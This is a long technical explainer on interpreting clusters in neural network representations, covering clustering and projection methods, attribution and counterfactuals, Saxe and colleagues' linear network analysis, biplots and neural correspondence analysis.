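# Which input features organise the clusters in a neural network's internal representations

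## Representations, clusters and features

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers. When researchers record one such list for every input and plot the lists as points, the points often form groups, such as cells of one type, photographs of one kind of animal, or paragraphs about one topic. The plot shows that the groups exist, but not what their members have in common. Users of such plots commonly ask "Which original features cause these two clusters to be separated?", according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025). Answering this question takes further analysis.

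A biologist may ask which input features organise a cluster because an unexpected group of cells could be a discovery. Someone auditing a medical model wants to check whether the clusters depend on irrelevant features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that a network represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text annotations on the images, which have nothing to do with the disease.

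### From an input to a cluster

An input reaches the network as a list of numbers $x$. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function $g$, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. For the whole layer, this is $h = g(Wx + b)$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants. The next layer does the same to $h$. To study a layer, a researcher runs the inputs through the trained network and records $h$ for each. This vector of activations is the input's representation at that layer, and the space containing these vectors is the latent space. A thousand inputs and a layer of 768 units give a table with a thousand rows and 768 columns. A different layer gives a different table, possibly with different clusters. A representation is also commonly called an embedding. Huang, Witschard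 and colleagues (2023), in *VA + Embeddings STAR*, find no formally accepted definition of that term, but describe the usual aim as keeping similar data points close together.

A cluster is a group of representations closer to one another than to the rest, under a stated distance and algorithm. The most familiar algorithm is k-means, which Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, set out in three steps. Pick $k$ points at random as starting centres. Assign every point to its nearest centre. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, then repeat the assignment and the move until nothing changes. Applied to representations $h_i$ with centres $m_j$, the procedure lowers the total squared distance

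$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{h_i \in C_j} \lVert h_i - m_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $C_j$ is the set of points in cluster $j$. The border between two clusters consists of the points equally far from both centres, so it is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three.

Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim list the known weaknesses of k-means: the result depends heavily on the random start, the analyst has to choose $k$ beforehand, and every coordinate counts equally. A coordinate with a large spread therefore dominates the distance. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres, for example, can rearrange the clusters. K-means also doesn't indicate when the data has no clusters. An analyst who sets $k$ to five will normally get five clusters, even from a shapeless cloud of points.

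### Three ways to draw the points

Representations can have hundreds of dimensions, so researchers plot them in two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and uses these as the axes of the plot. No other linear projection to two dimensions keeps more of the variance. The share it keeps depends on the data. In the examples of de Bodt and colleagues, two components held 49.1% of the variance for cells from the mouse cortex and less than 7% for paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original columns, so an analyst can read off the weights, and a biplot shows them on the same plot as the samples.

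t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, not to preserve the overall spread of the data. It finds each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, then moves the points around a two-dimensional map until neighbours are close together and non-neighbours are apart. In its usual form, it produces only positions, with no formula for calculating a position from an input, so there are no feature weights to inspect.

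UMAP also preserves neighbours, but it pulls them together more strongly, so its clusters are tighter. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out small ones such as individual countries. The gap between two clusters on either map is a poor guide to their distance in the full space, and de Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on a two-dimensional map. It is safer to cluster the representations themselves and use the map for visual inspection.

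### Association, attribution, intervention

"Which features organise this cluster?" can mean at least three things. The association question is which features differ between the cluster and the other samples. The attribution question is which features the network used to place a sample where it is. The intervention question is which features, when changed, move the sample out of the cluster.

An invented example pulls them apart. A network receives three numbers for each patient: a temperature $a$ from one thermometer, a temperature $b$ from a second thermometer, and a correction $c$ that a nurse enters if the first thermometer is out of adjustment. Training has left the network with the one-number representation $h = a + c$, so it ignores $b$. Six patients arrive, all with $c = 0$. Their values of $a$ are 36.6, 36.8, 37.0, 39.0, 39.2 and 39.4, and their values of $b$ are 36.7, 36.7, 37.0,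 39.1, 39.1 and 39.4. With $k = 2$, k-means finds a healthy cluster centred on 36.8 and a fever cluster centred on 39.2, with the border at 38.0. For the last patient, whose reading is 39.4 on both thermometers, the answers are these:

| Input | Association: mean in fever cluster minus mean in the rest | Attribution: share of her distance from the average patient | Intervention: change that moves her out on its own |
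|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer $a$ | 2.4 | 1.4 | lower it by more than 1.4 |
| Thermometer $b$ | 2.4 | 0 | none |
| Correction $c$ | 0 | 0 | set it below −1.4 |

Association selects both thermometers, attribution selects only the first, and intervention selects the first thermometer and the correction. The correction is easy to miss because it never varied among these six patients, but the network depends on it. Without the correction as an input, attribution and intervention would both select only the first thermometer, $a$, while association would still select the second, $b$, as well.

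Association is the easiest of the three to compute. The interactive tool in *Contrastive analysis for scatterplot-based representations of dimensionality reduction* (2021) lets a user select a cluster and compares it with the remaining data, feature by feature. It reports a t-score, which is the difference in means relative to the spread within the groups, and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature were unrelated to the grouping. Such tests do not examine the network. *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) stresses this shortcoming, since the model that made the groups is available to the analyst. Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that are informative only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) contains a case in which neither of two inputs is associated with the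 outcome, but the pair together is informative. The same would happen with a cluster of all samples in which exactly one of two switches is on, if each switch is on half the time both inside and outside the cluster.

The zero for thermometer $b$ comes from the interventional version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Computing a Shapley value involves revealing the features in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when each feature is revealed. The versions differ in what they assume about the features still hidden. The interventional version treats them as independent of the known ones. For a linear function, each feature's share is then its weight times its distance from the mean, which for $a$ is 1 × (39.4 − 38.0) = 1.4. The observational version predicts the hidden features from the known ones. Since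 $b$ alone is enough to predict $a$ in this example, each thermometer gets 0.7, even though the network ignores $b$.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same difference on real records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but some observational importance, because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Chen and colleagues defend both methods, for different purposes. For a loan applicant who wants a lower predicted risk, changing the features with the highest interventional values worked far better than changing those with the highest observational values. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response to a drug, observational values recovered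 more of the 40. Interventional values are the natural choice for finding which features a particular network used, but the results apply only to that network. A retrained network may depend on thermometer $b$ instead. According to a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the individual model, stable across models and complete.

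Attribution can also assign importance to a feature that has no association with the cluster. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) construct two inputs, one equal to a signal minus a nuisance and the other equal to the nuisance itself. Adding them recovers the signal exactly, so a good model gives the nuisance full weight. If clusters follow the signal, the nuisance has the same average in all of them. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. They also give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to correct the reading. Intervention is ambiguous here too. Editing only the nuisance input changes the model's output, while a change to the nuisance in the world shifts both inputs in opposite directions and leaves the output unchanged.

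For plain k-means clusters, the intervention question has an exact answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025) take a sample, a target cluster and a list of features that may not change, and find the nearest point on the border by projecting the sample straight onto it. They cluster the input features directly, but the same projection works for the thermometer network because it is linear. The smallest change that brings the last patient to the border lowers $a$ and $c$ by 0.7 each. If the correction may not change, $a$ has to fall by the full 1.4. The answer therefore depends on which features the analyst allows to change and how the analyst measures the size of a change. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim point out that, with more than two clusters, a sample that crosses the border towards its target may land in some other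 cluster, so they project onto the target's whole region. In a nonlinear network, the border is generally not flat in input space, and the analyst has to search for a crossing.

Plumb and colleagues ran all three kinds of analysis on one synthetic dataset of 400 samples. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie near 0 or near 1, creating four groups. A third input is noise, and a fourth, $x_4$, is a near-copy of $x_1$. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each sample (here to two numbers) and rebuilds it, and compared two groups that differ in $x_1$. The group means differed by −1.02 in $x_1$ and −1.03 in $x_4$. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the sample, also flagged $x_4$. Their own algorithm searches for a single shift, with few non-zero entries, that moves the samples of one group into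 the other. It returned −1.09 for $x_1$ and 0.00 for $x_4$.

Plumb and colleagues count that zero as correct because they did not use $x_4$ to create the groups in their data. The zero is weaker evidence that the network ignores $x_4$, since it shows only that changing $x_4$ is unnecessary. An autoencoder has to reconstruct $x_4$ too, so we should expect it to encode $x_4$, and a search that penalises extra changes may drop a redundant input that the network uses.

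### From genes to learned features

So far, we have assumed that features have names. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use "feature" more broadly to mean any task-relevant property that a function can compute from an input, such as whether a sentence contains a certain phrase. It helps to distinguish these properties from the measured inputs, because the measured inputs themselves range from self-explanatory to meaningless.

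Genes and blood tests are among the easier input features to interpret because each has the same meaning in every patient and every analysis. An analyst can average haemoglobin over a cluster, compare the average with another hospital's, and have the result tested in a laboratory. Correlations between features and the large number of features can still cause problems. In a single-cell dataset, Plumb and colleagues found that the mean difference between two groups of cells had many hundreds of non-zero entries, and that it no longer reliably moved cells from one group to the other when only the 250 largest entries were kept.

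The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so its average over a cluster of dog pictures is close to useless. The same is true of the fifth token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit. Attribution can still map the pixels that mattered in a single image, but a person must then compare many maps and decide what they share. That person's conclusion, such as "ears", needs a separate test. Intervention is also harder, because changing one pixel rarely has an effect, and changing a whole region requires choosing what to put in its place.

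In a table of word counts, each column has an obvious meaning, but the individual columns of a language model's activation vectors do not. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover usable units by rebuilding each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. These entries, called SAE latents, are initially identified only by number. An analyst can establish that latent 4,117 is far more active inside a cluster than outside it without knowing what the latent represents. Someone has to read the texts that activate it and propose a name, which may be wrong. An analyst can also change the latent inside the network, but there may be no text that differs from the original in only that respect. Because the dictionary is learned, a second training run may not produce the same latent.

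## An exact joint map in a linear network with four items

The easiest case is a network for which one picture can show both the samples and the features, with positions that give every feature value exactly. Such a picture is a joint map. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that has one. They wanted to explain why children learn broad categories, such as animals, before narrow ones, such as birds. Their network receives the identity of a living thing and predicts its properties. It has one hidden layer and applies no nonlinear function:

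$$h = W^1 x, \qquad \hat y = W^2 h .$$

The single matrix $W^2W^1$ would give the same predictions, but the second layer changes the course of learning and creates a hidden layer in which clusters can form.

Their smallest example has four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
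| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input for each item is a list of four numbers, with a 1 in that item's place and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these inputs are equally far apart, so they don't make a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. Multiplying $W^1$ by an item's input picks out one column of $W^1$, which is the item's representation. Any clusters among the columns must therefore come from the properties the network learned to predict or from its starting weights.

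### Splitting the table into modes

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any table as a sum of simpler ones. For the property table $O$,

$$O = USV^T = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T .$$

Each term in the sum is a mode. Mode $\alpha$ gives every item $i$ a position $v_i^\alpha$ and every property $m$ a position $u_m^\alpha$, and it has a strength $s_\alpha$, the singular value. Each mode's item positions form a unit vector orthogonal to those of the other modes, and so do its property positions. A mode's contribution to one cell of the table is the product of the item's position, the property's position and the mode's strength.

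The item positions come from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, the two animals share two, the two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share only growth. These counts form a four-by-four table, $O^TO$. The lists $v^\alpha$ are its eigenvectors, which means that multiplying the table by one of them only rescales the list. One such list has 1 for each animal and −1 for each plant. After multiplication, the canary's entry becomes 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the other entries also triple in size. The strength of the mode is the square root of that factor, √3. Scaling the list to length one puts the animals at 0.5 and the plants at −0.5.

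The numbers below are calculated from the unscaled table of ones and zeros, not taken from the paper. Saxe and colleagues multiply the table by 2.8 in their simulation, which makes every strength 2.8 times larger but leaves the positions unchanged.

| | Shared by all | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | Oak–rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strength** | √7 = 2.646 | √3 = 1.732 | 1 | 1 |
| Canary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0 |
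| Salmon | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.707 | 0 |
| Oak | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Rose | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.707 |
| Grow | 0.756 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move | 0.378 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0.378 | −0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| Fly | 0.189 | 0.289 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Swim | 0.189 | 0.289 | −0.707 | 0 |
| Bark | 0.189 | −0.289 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Petals | 0.189 | −0.289 | 0 | −0.707 |

On the animal–plant mode, moving and having roots are at opposite ends because each belongs to both members of one group and neither member of the other. Flying is half as far out as moving because only one of the two animals flies. Growing is at zero because it doesn't distinguish the groups. Adding the contributions of the modes recovers the table. For flying, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 for the canary and 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0 for the salmon.

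Item and property positions determine each other. An item's position is the sum of the positions of its properties, divided by the strength, and a property's position is the sum of the positions of the items that have it, divided by the same strength. Saxe and colleagues use this to get around an old circularity in theories of categories. Knowing which properties matter for being an animal requires knowing which items are animals, and vice versa. The decomposition finds the categories and the properties that matter for them together, without labels.

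The SVD finds the modes for the whole table at once, however, so changing one property can rearrange the modes of items that don't have it. Saxe and colleagues add an eighth property, such as being brightly coloured, which only the canary and the rose have. The animal–plant mode remains, but the two narrow modes are replaced by one that separates the canary and rose from the salmon and oak, and another that separates the canary and oak from the salmon and rose. The salmon's modes change even though its properties don't. This can happen because the original narrow modes had equal strength, and the SVD can replace two modes of equal strength with any rotated version of the pair.

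The distances between items change less than the modes do. In the hidden layer of the trained network (described next), the canary's distance from the salmon goes from 1.41 to 1.55, while its distance from the rose stays at 1.65. The salmon is still the canary's nearest neighbour, so an analyst who has named the axes has not necessarily identified the clusters.

### Broad categories separate first

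Training begins with small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error of the predictions. If the steps are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, each mode grows almost independently of the others. Let $c$ be the first layer's weight for a mode and $d$ the second layer's. The network then carries that mode with strength $a = cd$, which should end up at $s$. The two weights change at the rates

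$$\tau \frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau \frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. Each layer's progress depends on the other layer's weight, so a mode that neither layer carries yet barely grows at all. Small starting weights also keep $c$ and $d$ nearly equal, which gives $\tau\, da/dt = 2a(s-a)$. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at $s$. Starting from a small value $\epsilon$, it comes within $\epsilon$ of $s$ after a time of about

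$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon} .$$

Stronger modes finish sooner. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the starting strength in Saxe and colleagues' simulation, the plain table gives 3.8τ for the shared mode, 5.6τ for animal–plant and 9.2τ for the two narrow modes. In a network with one layer of weights, the formula has no $1/s$ factor and the times become 10.2τ, 9.8τ and 9.2τ, so the modes are not learned in separate stages.

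Since each layer holds the square root of a mode's strength, item $i$ has the hidden representation

$$h_i^\alpha = \sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\; v_i^\alpha ,$$

apart from a rotation that leaves all distances unchanged. The squared distance between canary and salmon is twice the strength of the canary–salmon mode. The squared distance between canary and oak is the strength of the animal–plant mode plus that of one narrow mode. At 3.5τ these formulas give distances of 0.44 and 1.30, so a plot of the representations would show two tight clusters. At the end of training the distances are 1.41 and 1.65. K-means with $k = 2$ would still return the animals and the plants, but the gap that made the clusters obvious has mostly closed. How clearly a feature organises the clusters can thus depend on when training stopped.

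The same timing produces temporary mistakes. At 3.5τ the network has learned that the salmon is an animal but has hardly learned what distinguishes it from the canary, so its prediction for whether salmon fly is 0.43, which later falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

Broad distinctions are strong in this table because they affect more of its cells. The animal–plant mode involves all four items and six properties, while the canary–salmon mode involves two items and two properties. Saxe and colleagues prove a more general version for data they generate on a branching tree. Each property starts at the root with a value of plus or minus one and has a small chance of flipping on every branch, so items that split recently share more properties. Modes then get weaker with every level down the tree. But if categories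 at a middle level have opposite properties, so that their similarity is negative, that level can become the strongest and separate first.

Saxe and colleagues compare their results with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which followed much the same sequence. That network first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that training settings derived for deep linear networks also work well for deep nonlinear ones.

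### Reading the biplot

A biplot is a linear joint map in which the inner product of a sample's vector and a feature's vector approximates the feature's value in that sample. Ruben Gabriel introduced it in 1971. In *Biplots in Practice*, Greenacre (2010) constructs it by using the SVD to factor the data table into a left matrix of row coordinates and a right matrix of column coordinates.

Analysts normally centre the table first, by subtracting each property's average over the items. Here that removes the shared mode exactly, because all four items have the same position on it. Of the variance that remains, the animal–plant mode holds 60% and each narrow mode 20%. A plot of the animal–plant and canary–salmon modes therefore shows 80%. With the strengths divided evenly between items and properties, the coordinates are these:

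| Items | Position | Properties | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | (0.66, 0.71) | Move | (0.76, 0) |
| Salmon | (0.66, −0.71) | Roots | (−0.76, 0) |
| Oak | (−0.66, 0) | Fly | (0.38, 0.71) |
| Rose | (−0.66, 0) | Swim | (0.38, −0.71) |
| | | Bark, petals | (−0.38, 0) |
| | | Grow | (0, 0) |

An item's value for a property, relative to the average over the items, can be read by dropping a perpendicular from the item onto the line through the origin and the property's point. The distance from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular, counted as positive on the property's side, is multiplied by the length of the property's vector. For the canary and flying, this inner product is 0.66 × 0.38 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.75, which matches the table, where the canary's value is 1 and the average is 0.25. For the oak and bark, the plot gives 0.25, but the true difference is 0.75. The missing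 0.5 belongs to the oak–rose mode, which the plot leaves out. This omission also places the oak and rose at the same point. A third axis would correct both errors.

The distance between an item and a property is a poor guide to their relation. Doubling every property's coordinates and halving every item's leaves all the inner products unchanged but alters all those distances. An analyst can also divide the strengths unevenly, by placing the items at $s_\alpha^p v_i^\alpha$ and the properties at $s_\alpha^{1-p} u_m^\alpha$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Every choice reproduces the same table. The items, however, move relative to each other, as these distances over all the modes show:

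| Share of the strength given to items | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|
| None ($p = 0$) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Half ($p = 1/2$) | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| All ($p = 1$) | 1.41 | 2.00 |

With $p = 1$, the distances between items equal those between their columns in the original table, so this is the natural choice for studying clusters of items. With $p = 0$, all four items are equally far apart and the clusters disappear. The inner products between property vectors then match those in the data, so this choice suits the study of properties. Correspondence analysis, a related method for tables of counts, involves a similar choice.

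In a trained network, the weights determine how the strengths are divided between items and properties. Saxe and colleagues' solution for small starting weights divides them evenly, placing items at $\sqrt{s_\alpha}\,v_i^\alpha$ and properties at $\sqrt{s_\alpha}\,u_m^\alpha$. The property positions are the rows of $W^2$, so a researcher can read them from the network without an SVD.

These positions also determine how the network generalises. Saxe and colleagues add a new item, a "blick", and teach the network only that a blick can move, holding the old weights fixed. Learning adds a column to $W^1$ that points in the same direction as the vector for moving. The network's prediction for any other property is then the inner product of that property's vector with the vector for moving, divided by the squared length of the vector for moving. In the plain table, the predictions are 0.79 for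 growing, 0.5 each for flying and swimming, and −0.21 for having roots, so the network treats the blick as an animal.

### The version for input features

In this example, moving, having roots and the other properties are outputs of the network. The biplot relates the clusters to these predicted properties and contains no input features. The only inputs are the four identity switches, which contain no information beyond the item's name. To find the input features behind a cluster of cells or patients, an analyst needs a map that relates the hidden layer to the inputs.

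For a linear encoder, meaning the part of a network that turns inputs into representations, that map follows directly from matrix multiplication. If $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$, then

$$h = Wx = \sum_j x_j w_j .$$

Each input feature has a position $w_j$, and each sample's position is the sum of these positions, weighted by the sample's feature values. A constant term $b$, if the layer has one, shifts every sample by the same amount.

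Suppose a second network receives the seven properties as inputs and uses their animal–plant positions as its weights. PCA applied to the table would give its first axis the same weights. The canary grows, moves and flies, so its representation is 0 + 0.577 + 0.289 = 0.866. Moving accounts for two thirds of that value and flying for the rest. The salmon is also at 0.866, and the oak and rose are at −0.866.

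Those shares assume a baseline of zero, an imaginary input that has none of the seven properties. If the baseline is instead the average item, which has a value of one half for both "move" and "roots", the canary's position is still 0.866 but the shares change. Moving and the absence of roots each contribute a third, flying a quarter, and the remaining properties a twelfth in total, whereas roots contributed nothing under the zero baseline. Both divisions are exact, so the analyst has to choose a baseline based on whether the question is what the canary has or how it differs from the other items.

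The arithmetic is simpler for two clusters, because the baseline cancels. The vector from the centre of cluster $B$ to the centre of cluster $A$ is

$$\bar h_A - \bar h_B = \sum_j (\bar x_{j,A} - \bar x_{j,B})\, w_j .$$

Each term multiplies a feature's association (the difference in its mean) by the weight the network gives the feature. In the second network, the centres are 1.73 apart, and two features, moving and having roots, account for two thirds of that distance. A feature contributes nothing if its column is zero, as with the second thermometer in the earlier example, or if its means are equal, as with the nurse's correction.

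This map is read by adding vectors, whereas the biplot is read by taking inner products. A long column $w_j$ is not by itself evidence that feature $j$ organises anything, because changing the feature's units can make the column a thousand times longer while leaving the products $x_j w_j$ the same. It is safer to plot each column multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, or to plot the terms of the sum for the two clusters being compared.

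When two inputs are always equal in the training data, only the sum of their columns affects the representations, so training examples can't determine how the weight is divided between the two. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) includes this case in its general solution for two-layer linear networks, in which the first layer's weights can be anything along any input direction that the training data never contain. The identity $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$ remains exact and correctly describes what the network would do if the two inputs differed, but it gives no reason based on the data for preferring one input to the other.

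### The same predictions with different clusters

Even without such duplicates, the predictions leave much of the hidden layer undetermined. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, multiply the hidden representations by it, and let the second layer undo the change. Saxe and colleagues write the resulting family as

$$W^1 = Q\sqrt{A}\,V^T, \qquad W^2 = U\sqrt{A}\,Q^{-1},$$

where $A$ holds the strengths $a_\alpha$. In the product $W^2W^1$, the $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel, so every member of the family makes the same predictions. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, the distances between representations stay the same and so do the clusters. Otherwise they can change. The scalings of the biplot are a mild example, since giving all the strength to the items amounts to choosing $Q = \sqrt{S}$.

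For the four items, a less mild choice of $Q$ gives a hidden layer of four units with these representations:

| Item | Representation |
|---|---|
| Canary | (1, 0, 0.1, 0) |
| Rose | (1, 0, −0.1, 0) |
| Salmon | (0, 1, 0, 0.1) |
| Oak | (0, 1, 0, −0.1) |

The canary is now 0.2 from the rose and 1.42 from the salmon, but a second layer can still reproduce all 28 cells of the table. Flying needs the weights (0.5, 0, 5, 0), which give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the canary, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the rose and 0 for the others. Moving needs (0.5, 0.5, 5, 5). Every inner product between an item and a property is exact, so this is still a perfect joint map. Its clusters are canary with rose and salmon with oak. No property in the table belongs to just the canary and the rose, so an analyst looking for one that unites them would not find it.

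This arrangement needs large weights. Its squared weights sum to 208, whereas the minimum for the same predictions is 12.8. Saxe and colleagues prove that $Q$ must be a rotation or reflection when this sum is at its minimum. Training from small random weights comes close to that minimum, so they can give a single formula for the hidden representation.

They tested the role of the starting weights by training four networks, each with 32 hidden units, on the four items. Two networks started with very small random weights and two with large ones. All four learned the same predictions. The two that started with small weights had different responses in their individual units but nearly identical similarities between items, as expected if their representations differed only by a rotation. The two that started with large weights differed in both respects. A cluster in a network that started with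 large weights may therefore be a result of its random starting weights.

Braun and colleagues show that the hidden layer has more freedom than $Q$ describes. In the general case, it can also contain input features that are irrelevant to the task, provided the second layer cancels their effect on the output. Such a feature could organise the clusters without affecting any prediction. With enough hidden units, the representations can be arranged in almost any way, which Braun and colleagues illustrate by arranging the items of a similar task in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a trained nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits so that its representations formed a picture of two elephants while its predicted labels on the training images stayed the same.

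They then looked for pressures that would rule out such arrangements. Resistance to noise in the weights does, because this noise adds an expected error that grows with the size of the hidden representations and of the second layer's weights. For inputs that only name the item, this added error is the same sum of squares as before, up to the scaling of the noise. It would therefore be about sixteen times as large in the canary–rose network as in the network with the smallest weights. In the linear case, the solutions that best resist weight noise all have the same similarities between samples, and the training data alone determine those similarities. Resistance to noise in the inputs doesn't rule out the arrangements, because it depends only on the combined matrix $W^2W^1$, and neither does good performance on new data.

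## Joint maps of samples and features in nonlinear models

In a linear network, one matrix relates every sample to every feature, so a feature can have a single arrow that is correct everywhere on the map. A nonlinear network has no such matrix, so adding ginger may move one recipe left and another right. Several methods still put samples and features on one map. Most rely on a rule that statisticians developed for tables of counts, which places each item at a weighted average of the items it goes with.

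### The averaging rule

Correspondence analysis is the method for counts. Suppose a laboratory counts the RNA molecules from two genes in two cells:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 8 | 2 |
| Cell B | 2 | 8 |

Dividing by the total of 20 gives proportions $p_{ij}$ of 0.4 and 0.1. Each row and each column holds half of the molecules, so if cells and genes were unrelated, every proportion would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With $r_i$ for the row's share of the total and $c_j$ for the column's, the standardised residual is

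$$q_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - r_i c_j}{\sqrt{r_i c_j}} ,$$

which is 0.3 for cell A with gene 1 and −0.3 for cell A with gene 2. The singular value decomposition of these residuals has one mode, with strength $\sigma = 0.6$. Dividing the mode's row positions by $\sqrt{r_i}$ and its column positions by $\sqrt{c_j}$ gives the standard coordinates, which are 1 and −1 for the cells and likewise for the genes.

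Now leave the genes at 1 and −1 and put each cell at the average of the genes, weighted by where its molecules come from. Cell A has 80% of its molecules from gene 1 and 20% from gene 2, so it goes to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That is its standard coordinate times the strength of the mode, and the same holds for every table. The rule also works in the other direction, with the cells at 1 and −1 and the genes at averages of the cells, but the two versions make different pictures. Analysts also use two symmetric scalings, which treat both sides alike:

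| Scaling | Cell A | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Distance from A to gene 1 | Distance from A to gene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells at averages of genes | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Genes at averages of cells | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Both in standard coordinates | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both multiplied by the strength | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

In the last two rows, cell A and gene 1 are at the same point, although a fifth of the cell's molecules come from the other gene. When both cells and genes have standard coordinates, the map also doesn't show how strong the relation is. If the counts were 6 and 4 instead of 8 and 2, the strength would fall to 0.2, but every point would stay at 1 or −1. The averaging map would show the change by moving cell A to 0.2.

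Even on the averaging map, the nearest gene need not be the informative one. Add a third gene with 90 molecules in each cell. Recalculating puts genes 1 and 2 at 3.16 and −3.16, gene 3 at 0 and cell A at 0.19. The cell is now 0.19 from gene 3, which does not distinguish it from cell B, and 2.97 from gene 1, which does. Inner products avoid this mistake. Multiplying the cell's position by the gene's gives 0.6 for gene 1 and 0 for gene 3, and adding 1 to each gives the exact ratio of the observed to the expected count, 1.6 and 1. With more modes, the products add up:

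$$\frac{p_{ij}}{r_i c_j} = 1 + \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha f_i^\alpha g_j^\alpha ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the standard coordinates of the rows and columns.

### Replacing the table with two networks

Correspondence analysis needs a row for every distinct sample. Recipes made from 146 possible ingredients could need $2^{146}$ rows, and a continuous measurement such as acidity must be divided into bins before it can be given rows. *Correspondence Analysis Using Neural Networks* (Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon, 2019) avoids this by using an equivalent definition of the standard coordinates. The first pair consists of a function of the row and a function of the column, each with mean 0 and variance 1, chosen so that their correlation is as high as possible. In the small table, the two functions have the same value (1 or −1) for 16 of the 20 molecules and opposite values for the other 4, so their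 correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is the strength of the mode. Later pairs must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The functions don't have to come from a table. Hsu and colleagues train one network $\tilde f$ on the first variable and another, $\tilde g$, on the second, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\tilde f(X) - \tilde g(Y)\rVert^2 ,$$

where the matrix $A$ has to give the outputs $A\tilde f(X)$ unit variance and no correlation with one another. Without that condition, both networks could output zero for everything and reach a perfect score. A last linear step turns the outputs into standard coordinates. On two synthetic datasets with known answers, the estimated strengths came within 0.04 of the values that Hsu and colleagues give as exact.

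Their main example uses 39,774 recipes from 20 cuisines. The first network receives a recipe's ingredients, limited to the 146 most common, and the second receives its cuisine. The longer paper, *Correlated Embeddings of Pairs of Dependent Random Variables* (Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon), reports a score of 0.91 for the networks' first pair of functions, compared with 0.45 for ordinary correspondence analysis, 0.19 for a linear method and 0.66 for a kernel method. The kernel method is nonlinear but limited to functions of a form chosen beforehand. The two papers are inconsistent about whether their own scores are correlations or squared correlations, but the networks score highest either way.

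On the map, East Asian recipes lie on the right, Western ones on the left and Indian ones between them, while the second axis separates Mexican recipes from the rest. Curry lies near the Indian recipes, tortilla near the Mexican ones, and ginger closer to the Asian cuisines, although Western cooks use it too. The map looks like a biplot, but the method directly positions only recipes and cuisines. Hsu and colleagues place each ingredient by feeding the first network a recipe that contains only that ingredient.

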